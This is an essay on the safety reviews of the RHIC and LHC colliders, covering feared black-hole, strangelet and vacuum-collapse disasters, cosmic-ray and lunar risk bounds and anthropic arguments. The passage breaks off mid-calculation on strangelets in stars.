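# The Safety Review of the Large Hadron Collider and Its Lessons for AI

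## What people feared from the collider and how it was reviewed

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre ring-shaped tunnel under the border between France and Switzerland, near Geneva. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, built it between 1998 and 2008. Magnets steer two beams of protons around the ring in opposite directions at almost the speed of light. The beams cross at four points, where detectors record the particles that come out of the collisions. Before the machine started, some people feared that a collision could set off a process that would destroy the Earth. CERN commissioned two reviews, and the reviewers found no danger either time. The LHC then ran until 2026, and no such process occurred. This doesn't settle whether the reasons for going ahead were good enough in 2008, since a bad decision can also turn out well. Developers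 of advanced AI now face a similar decision, which is one reason to study how the physicists made theirs.

### The machine and its energy

Physicists wanted the LHC to test the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, and to look for anything the theory leaves out. They most wanted to find the Higgs boson, the last undetected particle in the Standard Model. Two of the LHC's experiments, ATLAS and CMS, announced its discovery on 4 July 2012. A more speculative hope was to find extra dimensions of space. Theories with extra dimensions supplied the main reason for thinking that the LHC might make black holes. For about a month in a typical year, the machine collided lead nuclei instead of protons to study the hot soup of quarks that filled the early universe. The worry about strange matter was mainly about those runs.

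Particle physicists measure energy in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a potential difference of one volt. A TeV is a million million electronvolts, which is still very little energy in everyday terms. According to CERN's *LHC Glossary*, 1 TeV is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ joules, about the energy of motion of a two-milligram mosquito flying at 0.4 metres per second. CERN designed the LHC to give each proton 7 TeV, so a head-on collision would involve 14 TeV. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) likened this to two colliding mosquitoes, which is accurate if each is flying at roughly a metre per second.

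The collision is unusual because all this energy sits in a pair of protons, a space about a million million times smaller than a mosquito. Exotic effects need energy packed into a tiny volume. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues point out in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that if total energy were the right measure of danger, hitting a fastball would be far riskier than any experiment at an accelerator laboratory.

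Each collision has only as much energy as two flying mosquitoes, too little to hurt anyone directly, so nobody feared the blast. In every serious doomsday scenario, the collision creates something tiny that then grows by consuming its surroundings.

### The feared disasters

The best-known fear was that a collision might squeeze enough energy into a small enough space to form a microscopic black hole, an object so compact that its gravity lets nothing out. It would then settle inside the Earth and absorb matter until the planet was gone. Under Einstein's general relativity, the LHC could not make a black hole, because gravity between individual particles is far too weak. But it might in some theories with extra dimensions, where gravity becomes strong at very short distances. Physicists expect any black hole that small to evaporate at once by emitting Hawking radiation, though Ellis and colleagues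 acknowledged that no experiment has been sensitive enough to detect this radiation directly. The remaining worry was therefore a stable microscopic black hole, one that for some unknown reason does not evaporate.

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in protons and neutrons. Some theorists have suggested that such matter could be more stable than ordinary nuclei. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how a strangelet might consume the Earth. It would have to carry negative charge, which theorists did not expect. It would then attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it, turn negative again and attract the next. Once it reached about a third of a billionth of a gram, it would be heavy enough to fall through solid rock to the Earth's centre, and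 the reaction might continue until the whole planet had become a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would instead gather a cloud of electrons, as any nucleus does, and stay where it was without starting this reaction.

In the third scenario, the damage would spread beyond the Earth. Physicists think of empty space, or the "vacuum", as a medium that can exist in different states, somewhat as water can be liquid or ice. If the space we live in is not in its lowest-energy state, a violent enough disturbance might push a small bubble of it into a lower-energy state. The bubble would grow at the speed of light, and nothing in its path would survive in its present form.

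Some critics also worried that magnetic monopoles, which are hypothetical particles, might break up protons. Others worried about a runaway reaction in the liquid helium that cools the magnets. CERN's *The safety of the LHC* briefly addresses both concerns. The reviewers spent most of their effort on black holes and strangelets.

### From the 1999 alarm to the first collisions

Physicists had asked questions like these before the public became alarmed. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) traces them back to Los Alamos in the 1940s, where scientists checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In 1983, when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States was still a proposal, Piet Hut and Martin Rees examined whether a collider could trigger a collapse of the vacuum and found that it could not plausibly do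 so.

The alarm came in the summer of 1999, when RHIC was almost ready to collide gold nuclei. *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner, who later went to court over both colliders, and a reply from the theorist Frank Wilczek. Wilczek compared strangelets to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Dar and colleagues suspected that this comparison set off the scare. On 18 July the *Sunday Times* ran the story with an editorial accusing scientists of acting first and asking questions later, and Brookhaven received messages from as far away as India and Australia, according to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears*. The laboratory's director, John Marburger, replied the next day that there was "no chance that any phenomenon produced by RHIC will lead to disaster".

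That July, Marburger also convened a committee of Wit Busza, Jack Sandweiss, Wilczek and Robert Jaffe, who chaired it. In September, Dar and colleagues at CERN released their own analysis of the strangelet risk. The committee's report went online in early October, about eleven weeks after Marburger's public verdict. Jaffe summarized it in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999), saying there were "no credible mechanisms" for a catastrophe. RHIC started in 2000.

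CERN's management saw that the LHC would face the same questions and asked for a report well in advance. The fourteen-page *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) found no basis for any conceivable threat.

Five years later, with the machine nearly finished, CERN asked for a second review, partly for scientific reasons. RHIC had by then produced years of data on how heavy-ion collisions make strange particles, and theorists had written much more about microscopic black holes. The standard reassurance was that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions on Earth for billions of years, but this didn't fully cover new particles that a collider could leave almost at rest, because anything a cosmic ray makes by hitting a stationary target flies off at high speed. CERN also faced public pressure. Wagner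 and a colleague had sued in Hawaii to stop the start-up, and Physics World's *CERN hopes LHC report will dispel doomsday fears* (2008) treated the new review as a response to such concerns.

Ellis and colleagues, the five physicists of the LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG), wrote the resulting review, which appeared in June 2008 and is generally known as the LSAG report. They repeated the 2003 conclusion and held that work done since then had strengthened it. CERN presented the report that month to its Council, which represents the governments of its member states.

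Operators sent the first beam around the ring on 10 September 2008. Nine days later, a fault in the magnets damaged more than fifty of them and shut the machine down for fourteen months, so the first collisions came in November 2009, at low energy. CERN then raised the energy in stages, from 3.5 TeV per beam in March 2010 to 4 TeV in 2012, 6.5 TeV in 2015 and eventually 6.8 TeV. The LHC has not yet run at the 7 TeV per beam that the reviewers cleared.

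As of late 2026, the collider is not running. Operators dumped the last beams on 27 June 2026, according to CERN's *Long Shutdown 3*, and crews are now removing 1.2 kilometres of the ring to make room for new equipment. In mid-September they cut the first connection between the old focusing magnets beside ATLAS and CMS. By the end of October, CERN had all eight of the new focusing magnets it was building itself ready to install. The first replacements should reach the tunnel at the start of 2029, according to CERN's *The disconnection of the LHC has begun*. The rebuilt machine, the High-Luminosity LHC, should switch on in 2030 (Conover, 2026, *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation*).

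"Luminosity" refers to the rate of collisions, and CERN expects up to ten times the rate of the original design. If physicists can show only that the chance of disaster per collision is below some figure, then ten times as many collisions makes the upper limit on the risk of the whole programme ten times as high, even though the physics of each collision is unchanged.

### Bounds, estimates and expected deaths

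Much of the argument over these reviews depends on whether a safety figure is a risk bound or a risk estimate. A risk bound is a ceiling that the evidence puts on a probability. Suppose a new model of kettle has boiled 10,000 times and never exploded. If the true chance of an explosion were 3 in 10,000 per use, a record that clean would occur only about one time in twenty, so the chance is probably below 3 in 10,000. It may be far lower, or even zero. If three kettles had exploded in those 10,000 uses, the best guess at the chance would be 3 in 10,000, and that would be a risk estimate. The figure is the same in both cases, but only the estimate is based on evidence that these kettles can explode.

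The best-known figure from the RHIC dispute is an upper bound of one in 50 million on the chance that ten years of collisions would produce a dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues reasoned that if collisions between heavy nuclei made such objects with any frequency, cosmic rays colliding in space would have made them too, and stars would be destroyed at a rate astronomers do not observe. This gave a ceiling of about 10⁻¹⁹ on the chance that a single gold collision at RHIC produces one. At some 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the ceiling for ten years of running is 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. Kent stressed that all the evidence behind this figure is consistent with a true risk of exactly zero, and that on current theory the risk *is* zero.

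Kent argued that an upper bound on the risk matters because anyone who bases the decision on the bound alone has to read it pessimistically, and ask whether they would still go ahead if they knew the risk was as high as the bound allows. A risk of one in 50 million is negligible for most purposes. It is roughly an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year, but a shark attack kills one person and the feared collider disaster would kill everyone.

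Expected deaths account for the size of a disaster as well as its probability. They are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 2,000 people comes to two expected deaths. With the six billion people alive when Kent wrote, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ comes to 120 expected deaths. This figure is an upper bound because the probability is one, and by far the most likely number of actual deaths was zero. Still, the bound looks much less reassuring as 120 expected deaths than as "one in 50 million". The probability would have to be below about one in six billion for expected deaths to fall below one.

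### What the dispute was about

People who disagreed about the colliders were often disagreeing about different things, and it helps to keep three questions apart.

The reviewers all thought that the colliders were safe, but for different reasons. Jaffe and colleagues relied on established theory and did not regard the bounds from cosmic rays as central to the case. Dar and colleagues doubted that theory could settle whether strangelets might form and survive, and based their case on astronomical observations. A critic could accept one of these arguments and reject the other.

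Physics cannot answer the question of how small a risk is acceptable. In the revised version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that they would not decide what upper limit was acceptable or weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity. Kent complained that hardly anyone had seriously examined the question, and wanted a limit agreed before the next experiment. The method for weighing the risk was also in dispute. Alvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists behind the one-in-50-million figure, called it "absurd" to multiply that figure by the world's population.

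The laboratories that wanted to run the machines chose physicists to review their safety. Physicists were an obvious choice because few other people could follow the calculations. Kent objected that knowing how strangelets behave does not qualify anyone to say how much risk the rest of humanity should bear, and that the debate needed experts with no stake in the experiment.

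## The argument from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are protons and heavier nuclei that arrive from space at close to the speed of light. A few carry far more energy than any accelerator can give a particle, which is why the reviewers of both RHIC and the LHC pointed to them as evidence of safety. The attraction of the argument is that it works without a list of the new particles a collider might make. It has four premises:

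1. Cosmic rays collide with the Earth and other bodies at energies equal to or above the LHC's.
2. Such collisions far outnumber the ones the LHC will make.
3. Any dangerous thing that LHC collisions can make, natural collisions can make too, and it would do the same damage.
4. The bodies that cosmic rays strike are still there, and their survival is good evidence that the collisions are harmless.

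Physicists can measure the energies and numbers of cosmic rays. Critics found gaps in the claims that the products of cosmic-ray collisions would do the same damage as those of collider collisions, and that Earth's survival is good evidence that the collider is safe.

### Counting the natural collisions

Comparing cosmic rays with the LHC requires working out how much energy each collision has available for making new particles. In the LHC's head-on collisions, all 14 TeV is available. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is nearly at rest, and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, much as the wreckage slides on when a moving car hits a parked one. If a proton of energy E strikes a proton at rest, the available energy is about √(2Em), where m is the proton's mass expressed as energy, roughly 0.00094 TeV. To reach 14 TeV, E must be about 100,000 TeV, or 10¹⁷ electronvolts.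 Astronomers have observed cosmic rays of around 10²⁰ electronvolts, whose collisions have about thirty times as much available energy as the LHC's. The conversion assumes special relativity, as Ellis and colleagues noted, and laboratory tests have confirmed that theory accurately at similar speeds.

Ellis and colleagues put the flux of cosmic rays above 10¹⁷ electronvolts at 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per square centimetre per second, or about one per square kilometre every half-hour. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so the planet receives about 250,000 of these cosmic rays a second. Over 4.5 billion years, or 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, they have produced more than 3 × 10²² collisions. CERN designed the LHC to produce a billion proton collisions a second in each of its two main detectors for about ten million seconds a year, or about 10¹⁷ collisions per detector in roughly ten years. Cosmic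 rays have therefore produced roughly as many collisions on the Earth as a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes would.

Cosmic rays have caused more of these collisions on Earth than the LHC will only because the Earth is so old. While the LHC is running, collisions occur in a single detector about 4,000 times as often as cosmic rays of equivalent energy hit the whole planet.

The count is uncertain because nobody knows exactly what the most energetic cosmic rays consist of. If they are heavy nuclei, the protons and neutrons inside them share the energy, so fewer of the collisions match the LHC's. Ellis and colleagues calculated that nuclei containing A protons and neutrons would cut the total by a factor of about A. If all these rays were iron nuclei (A = 56), the hundred thousand programmes would shrink to about two thousand. In *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at √s ≥14 TeV with LHC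 luminosity*, Taylor (2008) assumed mostly protons and separately estimated 6 × 10²² collisions on the Earth in four billion years. This is about twice the LSAG figure, which is close agreement for an estimate of this kind.

The Sun has about 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so cosmic rays have produced as many collisions there as about a billion LHC programmes would. Our galaxy contains about 10¹¹ stars of similar size, and the visible universe contains about 10¹¹ similar galaxies. Ellis and colleagues estimate the total for the universe at about 10³¹ programmes, with the equivalent of another 3 × 10¹³ added every second.

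These totals put an upper bound on the risk, just as the number of kettles that never exploded did. If N programmes have passed without a disaster, the chance that the next one causes one is probably below 3/N. The table applies this rule to the LHC, assuming the rest of the argument holds, and converts each bound into expected deaths among the 6.7 billion people alive in 2008.

| Where the collisions took place | Equivalent LHC programmes | Ceiling on the risk of one programme | Ceiling in expected deaths |
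|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁵ | 3 in 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Sun | 10⁹ | 3 in a billion | 20 |
| Visible universe | 10³¹ | 3 in 10³¹ | effectively none |

The Earth's record of cosmic-ray collisions is less reassuring than "a hundred thousand LHCs" suggests, and the very low upper limits on the risk come from the Sun and other stars. The argument also weakens at higher collider energies, because very energetic cosmic rays are rare. The Stanford theorist Peskin, in *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?*, warned that physicists have little experience of cosmic-ray collisions above 100 TeV. If the flux keeps falling as steeply as Ellis and colleagues describe, the Earth has received about 2,600 times fewer collisions above 100 TeV than above 14 TeV. The Earth's total above 100 TeV would then be only about forty times the number produced by a 100 TeV collider that made as many collisions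 as the LHC.

### Vacuum collapse

The numbers are most impressive for vacuum collapse. The bubble would spread at the speed of light, so it wouldn't have to start near the Earth or come to rest anywhere. A collapse at any place and time from which light could have reached us by now would already have destroyed us. Physicists call this region our past light cone, and it includes most of the history of the visible universe.

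In their 1983 study, Hut and Rees counted collisions in open space between two cosmic rays. Two very energetic rays seldom meet, but when they meet head-on, the energy of both is available to the collision. Hut and Rees estimated that about 100,000 such collisions had taken place in our past light cone at 10²⁰ electronvolts or more, about seven million times the LHC's collision energy. *Vacuum Stability* explains that their study left open what would happen when heavy nuclei collided, so Hut extended the analysis to them a year later.

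Jaffe and colleagues updated that second count for RHIC, estimating that 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei had occurred in our past light cone at RHIC's energy. RHIC was expected to produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its lifetime, which puts the ceiling on the chance of a vacuum collapse at 2 × 10⁻³⁶. However, RHIC collided gold, and nuclei that heavy are about 100,000 times rarer than iron among cosmic rays. Because each collision requires two of them, the count falls by a factor of 10¹⁰ and the ceiling rises to 2 × 10⁻²⁶, still far below any risk that people worry about.

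Since then the idea that our vacuum might be unstable has become less speculative. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, explains that the best current measurements, including the mass of the Higgs boson, suggest that a lower-energy state exists, though the measurement errors are large enough that the vacuum could still be stable. Strumia also calculated that starting a collapse would take about a thousand overlapping Higgs bosons with a combined energy of around 500 joules, more than 200 million times the energy of an LHC collision. Extra energy alone would not be enough, because the chance of two colliding particles turning into a thousand Higgs bosons in the right arrangement is of the order of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10⁴³⁴.

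Strumia thinks the usual counts of cosmic-ray collisions are far too low, perhaps by tens of orders of magnitude, because they treat the rays as evenly spread through space. The rays would be much denser near the objects that accelerate them and would collide more often there, which would strengthen the evidence on two-particle collisions. But a thousand cosmic rays have never collided at once at such energies. If a fanciful future machine could focus a thousand Higgs bosons on one point, the cosmic-ray argument would not show that it was safe, because the argument covers only conditions that have occurred naturally.

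### Fast products and slow ones

Apart from vacuum collapse, the main scenarios require the dangerous object to stay inside the Earth, so its speed matters. The difference in speed between particles made by cosmic rays and those made by the LHC was one of the reasons for the 2008 review. Taylor's figures imply that a 14 TeV particle made by a cosmic ray would travel less than three metres per second slower than light and cross the Earth in about four hundredths of a second. In the LHC, the momenta of the two colliding protons cancel, so a heavy new particle can come out almost at rest. If it moved at less than 11 kilometres per second, the Earth's escape velocity, the planet's gravity would trap it.

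In principle, cosmic rays could have been making dangerous particles for billions of years without harm, because the particles all flew straight through the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008) examined this possibility in detail in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They found that most black holes from the LHC would also be too fast for the Earth to hold, partly because the colliding quarks and gluons inside the protons rarely have equal and opposite momenta. They still assumed that some would be slow enough to stay.

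Whether the speed gap matters depends mainly on electric charge. Any charged particle passing through matter loses energy to the surrounding electrons and nuclei. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop a fast black hole with one unit of charge if its mass were below about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop one with a mass well above 100 TeV. Magnetic monopoles lose energy about a hundred times faster, so the Earth would stop them easily. Most black holes would start out charged because quarks are charged. The cosmic-ray argument still works for all these objects, though for the heavier black holes it depends on the Sun's survival rather than the Earth's.

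The cosmic-ray argument fails for a stable black hole with no charge. Peskin calls such an object "slippery" because its radius would be a thousandth of a nucleus's, and it would pass through the Earth with only a few glancing collisions. The Sun could not stop it either. Cosmic rays have carried out the equivalent of a hundred thousand LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun, but the survival of both is therefore no evidence against this danger. The scenario is hard to reconcile with theory, because a black hole would shed its charge by a process closely related to Hawking radiation, and this one would have to lose its charge without emitting Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that allows this. They took the possibility seriously anyway and looked for evidence in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a neutral black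 hole.

Strangelets raise a different problem, because a fast one might break apart before it stopped. The bounds based on the Moon therefore depend on assumptions about the strangelets' speed.

### Whether survival counts as evidence

Taylor was confident enough to promise every friend a bottle of 1945 Mouton Rothschild if his conclusion proved wrong, though nobody would then have been left to collect. The Earth's survival has a similar weakness as evidence, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it.

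In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Suppose a vacuum collapse typically sterilized each neighbourhood of the universe every 10,000 years. Almost every planet would be gone, but anyone still alive would look back on an unbroken history just like ours. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that the Earth's long survival doesn't show that such catastrophes are rare.

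For black holes and strangelets, looking at other bodies is a simple way around the survivorship problem. If Mars had turned into a black hole, people on Earth would probably have survived to see it vanish from the sky while its gravity still pulled on the other planets. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has done this in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see stars more than ten billion years old. This method doesn't work for vacuum collapse, because the first sign of it would arrive together with the bubble. The survivorship problem therefore most affects vacuum collapse, the danger for which the collision counts are most impressive.

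Tegmark and Bostrom got around this by using the date of the Earth's formation. Suppose collapses sterilize any given region at random, on average once every τ years. The chance that the region is still intact after t years is then e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, few regions last long, so most observers should live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. Multiplying the number of habitable planets that formed at each time by e^(−t/τ) gives the formation dates that observers should expect. With a τ of one billion years, for example, this factor is about sixty times smaller for a planet that formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang than for one that formed after five billion.

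The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late if collapses were frequent. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this date with a published estimate of when habitable planets formed. They ruled out an average time between such catastrophes, τ, below 2.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence, below 1.6 billion at 99 per cent and below 1.1 billion at 99.9 per cent, and summarized the result as at most one catastrophe per billion years. The RHIC review had suggested that natural events of the dangerous kind are at least a thousand times as frequent as those in accelerators, so they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year and called it "reassuringly small".

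Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that for most catastrophes the date gives no information about the risk. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet has the same chance of lasting its next four billion years whenever it formed. The formation date matters only if the catastrophe can also prevent a planet from forming, and an asteroid can hit a planet only after it has formed. Kent is right, but the objection doesn't affect vacuum collapse, because a bubble that came through before the Earth formed would have prevented it from forming. Vacuum collapse is also the only case in which Tegmark and Bostrom needed the date, since for the others they could point to surviving planets and stars.

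Kent also disputed the figure of 10⁻¹². He argued that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the RHIC review showed only that accelerators posed less than a tenth of the natural risk, rather than less than a thousandth. That would raise the upper limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

For vacuum collapse at the LHC, the real margin is much wider than either figure. The Earth's formation date implies that natural collisions set off a collapse within reach of us at most about once every billion years. In that time, natural collisions amount to about 10³⁰ LHC programmes, so the chance that a single programme at CERN sets off a collapse is at most around one in 10³⁰. This estimate is rough, but it could be wrong by several powers of ten without changing the conclusion.

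Philosophers still dispute whether survivorship distorts the evidence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people who estimate risks from past frequencies will systematically underestimate the risk of any catastrophe that would have wiped out observers. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that this counts only half the evidence. He imagines a planet where each generation faces an unknown chance of a giant volcanic eruption, and each eruption has a known chance of ending life. Someone born after many generations studies the rocks and counts the eruptions. The count will tend to understate the true rate, because a history with many eruptions would probably have included a fatal one. But life's long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair estimate.

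Tegmark and Bostrom disagree with Thomas about whether our existence is evidence of how often catastrophes happen. Thomas compares two studies of people who eat a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100, their age shows nothing about the diet. If the researcher chose the ten when they were young and all of them reached 100, their age shows a good deal about it. Tegmark and Bostrom take our survival as given, as in the first study. Thomas treats it more like the result of the second, because a high rate of catastrophe would have made it unlikely. His view fits the ordinary rules of evidence better, though someone who thinks catastrophes are frequent can answer that a large enough universe would always contain a few planets where people survived.

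### What the safe running shows

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much the LHC's safe record should change anyone's mind. The new odds between two hypotheses equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the outcome's probability under the first hypothesis to its probability under the second.

Survival is strong evidence against a hypothesis that predicted a large risk. The forum post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* works through an example about nuclear war. Suppose the world's chance of surviving the Cold War was either 1 per cent or 90 per cent, with each figure equally likely to be true. Having survived, people should favour the safer hypothesis by 90 to 1.

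Safe running is only weak evidence against a small risk. Suppose someone in 2009 thought it equally likely that the LHC carried no risk and that it carried a one-in-a-million risk of disaster over the whole period. The probability of safe running was 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.999999 under the second. After seventeen years without a disaster, the probability of the second hypothesis falls from 50 per cent to 49.999975 per cent. If the second hypothesis had put the risk at 50 per cent, its probability would have fallen from a half to a third. If survivors can't learn from their own survival, the probabilities don't change in either case, but for a one-in-a-million risk the dispute over survivorship makes no practical difference.

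A person who put the risk of catastrophe at one in a million in 2008 was 99.9999 per cent sure that the collider would run safely, as it has. Its safe running doesn't show that this estimate was wrong or that a one-in-a-million risk was acceptable.

The figure can also reflect doubt about the laws of physics. A physicist might be almost certain that the collisions are harmless but see a one-in-a-million chance that they are bound to cause a disaster within a few years. Running the machine safely for that long rules out this possibility and so lowers the estimated risk of restarting it, but doesn't show that the physicist's doubt was unreasonable beforehand.

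If each collision instead carries a small fixed chance of disaster, the LHC's own record is almost no evidence that future collisions are safe. At 95 per cent confidence, one programme without a disaster rules out only a risk above 95 per cent for another programme of the same size. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million programmes without a disaster. No collider will ever run that many, but the Sun's survival under cosmic-ray bombardment provides an equivalent record, at least for particles that the Sun can stop.

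The years without a disaster also can't rule out one that develops slowly. Peskin notes that in some theories with extra dimensions, a stable black hole trapped in the Earth could take thousands of years to consume the planet.

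## Strangelets and the bounds from the Moon and the stars

Natural collisions are weaker evidence against a strangelet disaster than against a vacuum collapse, because a fast strangelet may break up before it can do any harm. The physicists who reviewed RHIC therefore combined the evidence from space with theoretical reasons to doubt that a collider could make a dangerous strangelet.

Kent breaks the disaster down into five conditions, all of which must hold:

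1. Strange matter is stable.
2. Negatively charged strangelets can be stable, or at least long-lived.
3. Collisions in the collider can produce them.
4. A strangelet produced there survives the further collisions that slow it down in the surrounding material.
5. It then fuses with one nucleus after another, turning negative again each time, until it has consumed the Earth.

Kent wrote that physicists generally find the theoretical case against the first three convincing, but that if those three were true, the last two would also be plausible.

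### The theoretical case

Strange matter might be stable because of the exclusion principle, under which no two identical quarks can occupy the same state. When many up and down quarks are packed together, they fill the low-energy states, and the rest have to take higher ones. Strange quarks have their own low-energy states, so replacing some of the up and down quarks with strange quarks could lower the total energy, even though strange quarks are heavier. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that strange matter might therefore have less energy than ordinary nuclei. Ordinary matter could still last almost indefinitely, because changing one or two quarks in a nucleus into strange quarks raises its energy, and dozens would have to change at once to lower it.

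Jaffe and colleagues thought it unlikely but possible that strange matter is stable. In their models, it is stable only if one parameter is lower than physicists usually assume. The case against stability is stronger for the small strangelets that a collider might make, because a small lump has more surface for its size, and surface adds energy. Ellis and colleagues cite an estimate of 85 million electronvolts of extra energy per nucleon (a proton or neutron) for a strangelet the size of a ten-nucleon nucleus. A typical nucleus is held together by only about 7 million electronvolts per nucleon.

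The argument that a strangelet would be positively charged is stronger still. An up quark has a charge of +2/3, and down and strange quarks have −1/3 each, so equal numbers of the three add up to zero. Since strange quarks are heavier, a strangelet should contain slightly fewer of them, which makes it positive. Strange quarks could outnumber the others if the forces between quarks were much stronger than expected, because those forces are repulsive on average and weaker between heavier quarks. That would make the strangelet negative, but the stronger repulsion would also tend to push it apart, making it less stable. Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that there is no rigorous proof that a stable strangelet must be positive.

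A heavy-ion collision is unlikely to produce a strangelet, because strangelets are cold and dense and the collision is extremely hot. Jaffe and colleagues found this argument particularly compelling, and data from RHIC later strengthened it.

After that, theory gives little reassurance. A slow strangelet should survive impacts about as well as an ordinary nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues knew of "no barrier to the rapid growth of a dangerous strangelet". Growth might stall if the strangelet reached a size at which the stable charge was positive, but they could not calculate whether this would happen and did not rely on it.

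Physicists argued that a strangelet disaster would require several independent theoretical arguments to be wrong at once. The arguments are less independent than claimed, because they all depend on the same theory of the forces between quarks, and nobody can reliably solve its equations for strange matter.

### The Moon's survival

The Moon is a better test than the Earth because it has no atmosphere. Cosmic rays that reach the Earth mostly hit the light nuclei in air, which are unlikely to produce strange matter. Cosmic rays that reach the Moon hit rock, in which at least 1 per cent of the atoms are iron.

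Jaffe and colleagues calculated that cosmic-ray iron nuclei had struck lunar iron about 10²⁸ times in five billion years at or above the energy of the AGS, an older accelerator at Brookhaven. Strangelets from these collisions would usually move faster than those from RHIC and be more likely to shatter. To allow for this, the committee tried four assumptions about their speeds. Under two of them, strangelets on the Moon survived at least as often as those at RHIC. Under the most pessimistic, they survived roughly a million times less often, so the lunar collisions were equivalent to about 10²² RHIC collisions. Since the Moon survived them, the chance of a dangerous strangelet per RHIC collision is at most about 10⁻²². RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the total risk is at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

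That figure depends on the assumption that iron collisions at the AGS's energy are at least as likely to make strangelets as gold collisions at RHIC's energy. Other assumptions give much higher upper bounds for the same ten years.

| Lunar collisions treated as equivalent to RHIC's | First version of the review | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
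| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, AGS energy | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | no useful bound | no useful bound |

The ceilings rise because cosmic rays contain little gold and because energetic rays are rarer than weak ones. The revised figures are ten times lower because the first version did not account for the strangelets that would shatter at RHIC. The committee also wrote in the first version that the two middle rows left "a comfortable margin of error". It removed this phrase after Kent objected that a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth is not a comfortable margin.

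Jaffe and colleagues gave most weight to the lowest figure because they expected low-energy collisions to make strangelets more readily. That expectation is reasonable, but it makes the most reassuring number in the table depend on the theory that the evidence from the Moon was supposed to check.

All the lunar figures also depend heavily on the strangelet's speed, v. For a strangelet of size 20 with one unit of negative charge, the committee put the chance of surviving the slowdown in lunar soil at about e^(−350(γ−1)), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) and c is the speed of light. The chance falls from about 17 per cent at a tenth of the speed of light to about one in 20 million at three-tenths.

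The Moon's survival is therefore evidence that RHIC was safe only if some strangelets leave a collision moving slowly relative to the rock. Jaffe and colleagues thought this likely, because they expected strangelets to form among the fragments of the colliding nuclei, including those of the nucleus that had been at rest. Dar and colleagues considered a worse case, in which every strangelet forms at the centre of the collision and moves with the debris as a whole. Such a strangelet would be almost at rest at RHIC, but on the Moon it would be moving fast enough to be smashed to pieces, so the Moon's survival would not show that RHIC was safe. The same assumption would explain why an earlier experiment at CERN had done no harm. That experiment fired lead nuclei at a stationary target and recorded as many collisions as RHIC would in a century.

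### The rate of exploding stars

To cover this worst case, Dar and colleagues considered the rare cosmic rays that collide almost head-on in space with nearly equal energies, as particles do in a collider. A strangelet from the centre of such a collision would move away at less than a tenth of the speed of light. At that speed, its kinetic energy is about 5 million electronvolts per nucleon, less than the roughly 7 million that bind a nucleus, so it has a fair chance of surviving an impact.

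The calculation starts with p, the unknown chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet. Dar and colleagues counted only collisions between nuclei about as heavy as lead, at RHIC's energy or above. Over ten billion years, these collisions would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain 10¹⁶ × p strangelets on average.

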